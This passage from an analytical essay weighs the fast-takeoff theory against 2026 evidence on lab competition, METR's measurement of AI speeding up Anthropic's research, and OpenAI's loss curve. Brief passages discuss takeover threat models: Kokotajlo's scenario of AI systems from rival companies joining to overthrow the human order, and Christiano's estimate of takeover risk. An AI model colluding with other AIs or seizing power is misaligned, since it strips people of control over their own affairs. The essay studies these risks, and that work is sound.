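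Kokotajlo told a reader that the correction led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", since a takeoff spread over many projects makes a decisive lead less likely. He still thought one was possible, for instance if a single corporation was doing 30 percent of the relevant research when a takeoff of several years began. Another reader asked whether power should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, in which case the growing distance between the cars would matter. He allowed that it might, and suggested a possible check against the historical record. If power depends on the lead in ideas, the number of years of lead needed for world domination should have fallen in step with the rising pace of invention.

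The corrected argument is more useful than the original because it shows what self-improvement would have to change. A leader keeps its lead, measured in time, only if most of its progress comes from inside the company. AI that does the company's research could make this happen, because the company could keep the discoveries secret. *AI 2027* describes such a company, OpenBrain, which keeps its best model for its own research. Its Chinese rival catches up partly by stealing a copy.

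### The gap between the leading laboratories

*AI 2027* overestimated how far ahead the leading company would be in late 2025, and the laboratories stayed close in 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that six laboratories had a model scoring above 50 on its index in mid-July, up from two in early June. Over the same weeks, the lead of Anthropic's top-ranked Claude Fable 5 fell from four points to one.

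The table compares models from Anthropic and OpenAI over the following months. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and from the announcement of a revised set of tests later that month. The October figures come from a further revision, which based 60 percent of the index on tests with private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because the tests changed, only the margins within a row are comparable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the scores on a separate index by Epoch AI.

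| Date in 2026 | Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | Anthropic by 1 |
| 3 September | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | GPT-6 Astra: 61 | Anthropic by 5 |
| Later in September | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Neither |
| 27 October | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Anthropic by 1 |
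| Autumn | Lee | Claude Fable 5.1: 164 | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | OpenAI by 2 |

Three of the rows compare Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 is five points ahead in one, level in another and behind in the third, so the choice of test matters about as much as any difference between the companies. On Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better at mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering.

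Newer models didn't settle the order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and AI research. Google had also caught up quickly. On 27 October its best model was eight points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and three weeks later a new Google model had passed Opus 5.5.

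None of this looks like one project pulling away. But index points don't convert into a ratio of capability, so these figures can't go directly into the formula. A lag in months can be used instead, though analysts have measured that mostly for a different pair of competitors.

### The lag of Chinese and open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best ones in 2026 were Chinese. Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the older model's. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

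Later figures don't continue the rise. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on the day each model's weights came out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, was 64. By 3 December the last figure had reached 93 days, but only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Between releases the lag grows by one day each day, so a comparison needs either lags measured on release dates or averages.

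Other measurements give a larger gap. When Artificial Analysis revised its tests in October, the distance between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests, many of them private, caused this increase, so it is not evidence of a trend. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, an explanation Epoch AI considers plausible. The private tests may also exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and bugs at those providers can lower the scores.

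Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or not, have lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag might reach 9 months. Ahmed's reasons include export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

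A growing Chinese lag would be poor evidence for fast takeoff, because a shortage of chips would produce it even if self-improvement contributed nothing. The crackdown on distillation is more relevant because it concerns copying. If followers have been learning from the leaders' public models, leaders can slow them down by blocking distillation or by not releasing the models.

### Models kept inside the company

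Public indices leave out unreleased models, where the theory predicts the most important gap will open. Toner and colleagues warned in January 2026 that faster research could widen the difference between companies' best internal AI and the best AI available to the public. They wrote that, in the extreme case, research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting AI began to operate outside the company.

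By November there were signs of a large difference. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. Some of these models' work was public. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

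Mills also reports a debate about whether to keep the best future models for internal use instead of releasing them. Kokotajlo had predicted similar secrecy in 2019, but in his sketch companies hoard discoveries to stay ahead, whereas Mills's sources feared that nobody could control the models well enough to release them. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

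Someone who expects no takeoff could still expect companies to hold back a model that breaks into other people's computers, so holding one back for that reason is weak evidence for the theory. Internal use before release isn't new either, since companies have to test a model before they sell it. The theory would gain support if this period lengthened as AI took over research, or if companies used it to pull ahead of rivals. Mills's sources gave no figure in months, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the period is getting longer.

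The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, both surprised researchers with unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other, even in private. This is weak evidence, because the public saw only what each company chose to show, and mostly in mathematics.

Companies have become more secretive about their methods since Google published the transformer. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size or training, citing competition and safety. But the leading companies haven't gone quiet in Kokotajlo's sense, because they sell access to very strong models and release new ones every few weeks, and rivals can study what those models do.

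### Was the condition a rescue?

Supporters can respond to this record by saying that leads will widen only once takeoff is under way. For Bostrom's version of the theory, this is not an ad hoc rescue, because his 2014 comparison already implied it. The arithmetic of that comparison holds even if takeoff never happens.

Yudkowsky's 2008 version, by contrast, assumed that a small team would start the runaway phase far ahead of everyone else. A supporter who now adopts Bostrom's condition has given up an assumption that turned out to be wrong, and the theory should lose credit for it.

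The table puts Bostrom's condition and Kokotajlo's argument of 2019 through the five questions, as of early December 2026.

| Question | Leads widen only during takeoff | Secrecy can give a decisive lead even in a slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Several laboratories within months or weeks of one another | None observed: a reply to the argument that growth would be gradual and shared |
| Change and date | In Bostrom's version since 2014, but it replaces an assumption of 2008 | Kokotajlo, 2019; he withdrew the central step within about a year and a half |
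| New prediction | The gap in capability grows even if the gap in months stays the same | Leading companies hoard their ideas and "go quiet" |
| Did rivals expect it? | Partly: the arithmetic is common ground, but gradualists expect copying and trade to keep projects close | Partly: competition and safety are also reasons for secrecy |
| Observed? | Not yet | In part: secret methods and unreleased models, but also frequent releases |

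Kokotajlo deserves credit for his withdrawal. No failed forecast forced it, and in its comments section he rejected a reader's suggestion that the flaw left the essay's argument basically intact. The withdrawal also weakened the theory's claim, because it identified a force that shrinks leads as research speeds up.

The assumption that one project would be far ahead before takeoff now looks refuted. The theory's own supporters forecast a lead of 3 to 9 months for late 2025, but a year later the order of the top two companies still depended on which test one used. If takeoff hasn't begun, a large lead may still appear before it does.

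Nobody has tested the assumption that a lead will grow during takeoff, and present measurements could hardly test it. If the leader is one month ahead and capability doubles once a year, the follower is about 6 percent behind. If AI then doubles the speed of progress at both companies and the gap stays at one month, the follower is 11 percent behind. Present indices would not reliably show so small a change, because replacing some of their tests can turn a five-point lead into a tie. The close race of 2026 is therefore compatible with that assumption even if AI had already begun to speed up research, as some readers of OpenAI's loss curves believe.

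A follower three months behind would go from 16 to 29 percent behind in the same circumstances, so it is better to examine the lag of open-weight models. To separate the effect of self-improvement from that of export controls, one would compare open-weight developers that can buy the best chips. Amazon, for instance, released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure it was 175 days behind, further than the leading Chinese open-weight model, so access to chips is not the only factor.

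### A shorter gap needs a faster takeoff

The close race still makes a decisive lead less likely, even for someone who accepts the condition. A leader three months ahead gets an eightfold advantage if capability doubles every month. If the gap is one month, the same advantage requires capability to double every ten days. In Bostrom's example the gap was six months, so doubling every two months would be enough.

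Meanwhile, forecasts of takeoff have become slower. In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a takeoff of about a year, and Bostrom thought one of that length might or might not produce a decisive lead. Doublings every ten days remain possible if each round of training brings several doublings at once, or if AI can improve the software around a model without retraining it. But supporters now need that pace to argue for a decisive lead, whereas a slower one would once have been enough.

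Some supporters have responded by making the decisive lead less important. In his review, Kokotajlo wrote that he had begun to focus less on it and more on the point after which people could no longer prevent a catastrophe. In an exchange below the review, he described the danger as powerful AI systems joining together to overthrow the human order. Close competition between companies would not protect against this, since rival companies' AIs could take part together. This change preserves the warning about AI, but it doesn't explain why one project should win, and it abandons the claim Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about most in 2008.

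Supporters who still expect a decisive lead could make their forecast testable by specifying how much research AI must automate and how large a lead should follow. They might predict that once AI does nine-tenths of a company's research, the company's best internal model will be at least twice as capable as its nearest rival's. Outsiders would need access to internal models to check this. If companies stop releasing their best models, public indices may keep showing a close race while the gap between the unreleased models grows.

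## First measurements of AI speeding up AI research, 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had some of that access at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They studied internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen staff members.

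The mathematical versions of the theory predict that research speeds up noticeably as AI takes over more of it. If a supporter published a prediction of the size of this speedup and later measurements matched it, the programme would have its first confirmed novel prediction.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the estimates, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

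| Way of estimating | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The figure across all developers was lower, which METR thought might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

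METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. But AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help; researchers described only "signs of life".

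Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. One Anthropic researcher quoted by METR favours a non-AI explanation, but that explanation is redacted. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed this remark, and also that two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities was growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year.

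dprkay also redrew METR's graph to see how much depends on fitting straight lines. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its earlier Opus family. A new and stronger family can raise scores in one step, which a straight line may turn into faster progress. With the public models alone, one could argue that there had been a step and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models rule that out. But if one allows for both a step and a change of slope, progress after the step is about 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the benefits of using Mythos took ten weeks to appear. dprkay's own guess is that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently. A rising speed-up is what the theory needs, but the graph has too few points, with too much uncertainty in each, to establish one.

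### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November OpenAI released a different kind of measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining alone, the first of two main stages in training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt a common measure of progress for use in safety standards, and thought this mattered more than the help that publishing the record would give competitors.

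The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better. OpenAI tested its models on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. It fits two joined straight lines to their losses over time, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, these rates mean that the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before February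 2026 and about 17 percent a year afterwards. On the fitted lines, loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years.

The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The first line is also nearly flat, so a small change in its slope changes the ratio a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 in 2026, so the first part of the 2026 decline only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached.

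Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test set was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break.

The choice of training data could matter more. Raschka mentions working out how much code to include as one source of gains in pretraining. A company that trains on more code should get a lower loss on a test made of code, whether or not its models improve at anything else. Two months earlier, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had compared models on benchmarks instead, because loss on a fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data. They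 trained small models with each year's published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs only 3.7 times. Their models were tiny by the standards of 2026, but the objection to comparing loss applies to any series of models whose training data changed.

### Why the capability indices show no matching break

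Neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, rises faster in early 2026, although one would expect OpenAI's finished models to improve faster if its pretraining had begun to improve seven times as fast. On 5 December Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason in a short note, which Techkoll summarises. They think models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Improving this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from this ability before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the indices could rise steadily.

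There is good evidence that models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a model with much more reinforcement learning. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o3 scored 149. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the same problem on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that loss leaves out the second stage of training.

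METR's explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the loss curve as evidence of takeoff. If loss can stay flat for three years while models improve a great deal, it can also fall quickly without overall progress speeding up. A supporter of fast takeoff who uses this explanation to dismiss the steady indices can't also treat the factor of seven as a measure of how fast AI is improving.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so the slopes aren't directly comparable.

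### A two-year backlog at OpenAI

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered an explanation of OpenAI's curve that needs no help from AI. gw, another LessWrong commenter, cites two pieces of public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is very close to METR's break in February.

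On this account, OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods, but the company could not use them in a successful large training run. Once it solved that problem, it could apply all the methods together. It also had far more computing power than its last successful run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three or four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without claiming it is certain, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

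Unlike "AI sped up the research", this explains the flat part of the curve as well as the steep part. It also explains why the break is clearer at OpenAI than at Anthropic, whose pretraining had kept improving. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but that change is small enough to have had several causes.

The backlog explanation also predicts that the steep decline will slow once the delayed work runs out. The rate should then approach something like the average for 2022 to November 2026, which is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year on METR's two lines. If AI is driving the steep decline, the rate should hold or increase. The internal model missing from METR's fit has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the delayed work had apparently not run out by November.

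### Reasoning training reaching Anthropic late

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explained Anthropic's figures in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, replying to METR's assessment soon after it appeared. The best ECI scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. nostalgebraist examined each company separately and found that only OpenAI's scores had accelerated then. Anthropic's scores showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled.

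If AI had sped up research on top of the gains from reasoning, the pace of progress at the frontier should have doubled twice, to four times that of early 2024. Instead, each company sped up once. Almost nobody credited AI with the first speedup, because coding agents in 2024 were not good enough to help much. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should explain the second differently, when it may only reflect Anthropic adopting the same training method a year later.

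Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this. In April, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later scores. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, and the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR's estimates of time horizon changed similarly. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on them, the horizon had doubled every 7 months on the old figures but about every 3.5 months for recent models. So a new training method can lastingly double the rate of progress without AI contributing to the research.

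Nostalgebraist's account is weakest on timing. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so the explanation requires that Anthropic did not use such training on a large scale until later in the year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its computing power. METR saw some of this information and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, which carries weight even though readers can't check its reasons. METR is closer to nostalgebraist about the start of the acceleration, because it thinks non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025.

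Both rival explanations are reasonable, but together they require a coincidence. A training method would have reached one company late in 2025, and a backlog would have cleared at another early in 2026, just as coding agents were becoming good enough to help with research. A supporter of fast takeoff can explain the changes at both companies with one cause, the coding agents. But OpenAI's researchers had good coding agents too, so OpenAI's capability scores should have had a second break, and the public indices don't show one.

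### What would tell the explanations apart

Raschka asked to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If larger training runs explain the decline, the new models should lie further along the same curve as the old ones. If they lie below it, OpenAI found better methods. The plot would separate the two halves of gw's explanation, but it would not show whether people or AI had found the methods. OpenAI would also have to say when it discovered each one. Methods from 2024 would support gw's explanation, while a growing number from 2026 would suggest that AI was finding them.

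The most useful number for testing nostalgebraist's explanation would be how much reinforcement learning Anthropic used for each model. If it rose sharply just before October 2025, the case that AI contributed to the break would be much weaker. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes so much of the training compute that its share may not be able to double again. If so, progress that depends on raising this share should soon slow.

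Comparing the same kinds of models at each company would also help. METR's figures for Anthropic include unreleased models, whereas the public indices for OpenAI do not. Scores for OpenAI's internal models might show the missing second break or make its absence harder to explain away. A company could learn more by giving its newest model to a randomly chosen half of its research projects and comparing how fast the two halves progressed. This would put the company at a disadvantage in a close race, since half its projects would lack the best tool available.

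### Evidence from the research itself

Other studies measure what AI contributes to the research work, not the models that result. Anthropic found that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output had been steady from 2021 to 2024, rose once Claude could run code, and rose faster once Claude could work alone for longer. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

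Public contests let outsiders see who contributed what. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. In April, METR sorted the contributions by whether people or AI agents made them. But the winning entries show only ideas that worked, and an agent may have taken an idea from its training data instead of inventing it. The model has 124 million parameters and trains on eight chips, so a trick that helps there may not help a frontier laboratory. The contest gives better evidence about whether ideas run out. Some of the deeper ideas appeared late, one at record 58, so the competitors had not found all the important ones early.

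In August Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, also of METR, looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Unlike benchmarks, these records aren't designed around what current models can almost do. But faster progress in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean faster AI research, and the study came out before the autumn's mathematical results from unreleased models.

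By November, AI progress had become harder to measure with benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined public models on abilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right. Saturated benchmarks cannot measure further improvement, so the next AECI measurement might understate an acceleration or miss it.

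### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. Since compute did not grow faster, software had to make up the whole difference. Let *w* be software's share of progress before the acceleration and *m* the factor by which software research speeds up. Overall progress then speeds up by

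(1 − *w*) + *wm*.

For this to equal 2, *m* must be 3 if software accounted for half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 if it accounted for two-thirds. Cotra puts *m* at about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not be responsible for all of the speedup.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI labour can't replace. If labour and experiments matter equally, software research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour boost has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After allowing for several months of this, Cotra arrives at a required boost of roughly tenfold. This is as if each researcher had ten days of work time for every calendar day, rather than the help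 of nine colleagues.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In May METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to judge accurately how much AI helps them. In August Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at the leading companies at only about 2. If the excess over 1 doubled every five months, as he expected, uplift would not reach 10 until about December 2027. Coding is only part of research, and Anthropic may be ahead of other companies, but a gap this large suggests that one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

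### Who had predicted it?

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people, including METR's own team. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, but Mowshowitz thought a larger one had been obvious. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, though this was an early measurement rather than a prediction.

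*AI 2027* is the strongest candidate for a prediction. In April 2025, half a year before the break at Anthropic, it gave a speed-up of 1.9 for the end of 2026. METR's main estimate is also 1.9, but it covers all progress, including the part that comes from compute, while the scenario's figure covers software research alone. Cotra's formulas allow a rough conversion between the two, again assuming that software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress.

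| Estimate | Published figure | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | 1.45 to 1.6 |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Programmers at leading companies twice as fast | At most 1.2 to 1.3 |
| METR, November 2026, Anthropic only | 1.9 | 1.9, or 1.7 from AI alone |
| METR, November 2026, all developers | 1.4 | 1.4, or 1.3 if AI's share is the same |

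*AI 2027* predicted the acceleration well. It gave a number and a date beforehand, and its forecast was somewhat too low for Anthropic but closer than Greenblatt's. Mowshowitz puts events several months ahead of the scenario. Across all developers, the scenario's forecast is slightly too high and Greenblatt's upper figure is about right.

The programme deserves only limited credit. The scenario had set its starting level for 2025 too high. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate of the current boost implied a smaller speed-up than METR later found, so the programme can take credit for the 2025 forecast or the later caution, but not both. METR's estimate is also too uncertain to rule out 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the part that bears on the theory.

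The prediction also has trouble meeting the comparative condition for novelty, because gradualists such as Christiano had long expected AI to speed up research before it could replace researchers. METR's finding counts against people who thought AI would remain of little use in research. It is also awkward for Byrnes, who expected language models to remain tools like search engines, since a tenfold boost to labour would be far more than any search engine gave. But it doesn't favour fast takeoff over gradual takeoff.

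OpenAI's loss curve is even weaker evidence for the programme. When OpenAI published it, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without a forecast of the loss itself, the programme's supporters can fit the sudden drop into their theory only after the event, and supporters of gw's explanation can do the same with less effort.

By the five questions, *AI 2027* made a dated prediction that rivals partly shared, and METR has observed something like it, though the cause is still in doubt. This is the programme's best result so far on a forecast connected with self-improvement, and it counts for much more than the Olympiad medal.

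### A speed-up that a fizzle would also produce

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a twofold speed-up does not show that growth will sustain itself. Suppose AI has just cut the time in which software doubles in efficiency from a year to six months. If the exponent *r* in the growth equation is 1.2, the next two doublings take 11.2 months. If *r* is 0.8, and growth therefore fizzles, they take 12.9 months, about seven weeks longer. After four doublings the difference is ten months. An index with an error range from 1.5 to 2.8 could not detect the seven-week difference, though it might detect the ten-month one.

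The initial boost is the same in both cases because it depends on how much research AI can do, whereas *r* depends on what happens to the pace afterwards. Someone who expects a fizzle should therefore also have expected a speed-up at about this stage, so METR finding one doesn't count against that view, though it would count against it if the pace kept doubling.

Cotra thinks the acceleration may compound. According to the essay's subtitle, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if it does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. But whether the acceleration will compound is disputed. By Cotra's own calculation, a tenfold boost to labour only doubles progress, and the boost must keep growing to maintain even that, so the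 pace will fall back if better models stop making researchers more productive.

One of the curves Epoch AI compared goes to infinity at a definite date, as the growth equation does when *r* is above 1. On the three measures that had accelerated, the pair of straight lines did better overall, though several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. The data ended in April 2026, too early to show much about the speed-up that METR studied.

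Pachocki expects that AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If progress at Anthropic or OpenAI then runs at four times its old rate, the prediction of a fizzle will be much harder to defend, unless the companies bought the increase in another way, most obviously by spending more on AI labour. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, the value of the tokens used by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of that, dprkay thinks it can afford only a few more doublings. Until it reaches that limit, higher spending alone could speed up research, whatever the value of *r*.

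## The rival theories under the same test, 2008 to 2026

Lakatos held that only a better programme can defeat an existing one, so the record of fast takeoff's rivals matters. These rivals have also had to explain surprises, above all how quickly AI improved in 2026.

### Gradualism's two successes

Gradualists predicted the two developments that hurt Yudkowsky's 2008 theory most. Hanson expected in 2008 that competitors would share enough ideas to stay close together. Christiano wrote in 2018 that AI would be very valuable before any takeoff, and that the AI industry would have many well-funded competitors. Both were right, and Yudkowsky's theory had implied the opposite, so their predictions also meet the comparative condition for novelty. Bostrom's version allowed for both outcomes without predicting either.

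Hanson's prediction that no laboratory would get far in front has held up better than his reason for it, which was that broad ability would need many tools from many teams. Instead, one network could translate, write programs and prove theorems, and the laboratories stayed close largely because they could all follow the same fairly simple method. Hanson was also wrong about which technology would lead. He expected software copies of human brains to arrive between about 2028 and 2068, before any other kind of human-level AI. The first of those dates is still to come, but another kind of AI is far ahead.

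Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might be centuries away now looks badly wrong, although many others erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected less, superforecasters most of all. But this error is about when powerful AI arrives, and Hanson's forecast that the economy would then double every week to every month remains untested.

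Christiano's timelines have shortened a lot. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers don't slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year at about 10 percent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks the laboratories should stop working on better algorithms now.

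Christiano has changed the date more than the theory. He always accepted that AI would eventually cause explosive growth. But his new forecast is hard to reconcile with his old prediction that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Suppose output grew by 3.5 percent a year from late 2023 to late 2026, or about 11 percent in total. It would then have to grow by another 80 percent in a single year to complete a four-year doubling by late 2027. So if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and output then doubles within a year, the old prediction will have failed. It could still hold if superintelligence took several years to affect the economy.

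Evidence may already count against another of his forecasts. In 2022 he expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at that company. Yet part of the November interview is about why revenue growth is slowing if progress has doubled. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. AI can produce more value than its makers collect in sales, so the forecast may have held. But gradualists expect large effects on the economy to come before such a speedup in research, so slowing revenue growth alongside faster research would be awkward for them.

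### Thorstad's case for a fizzle

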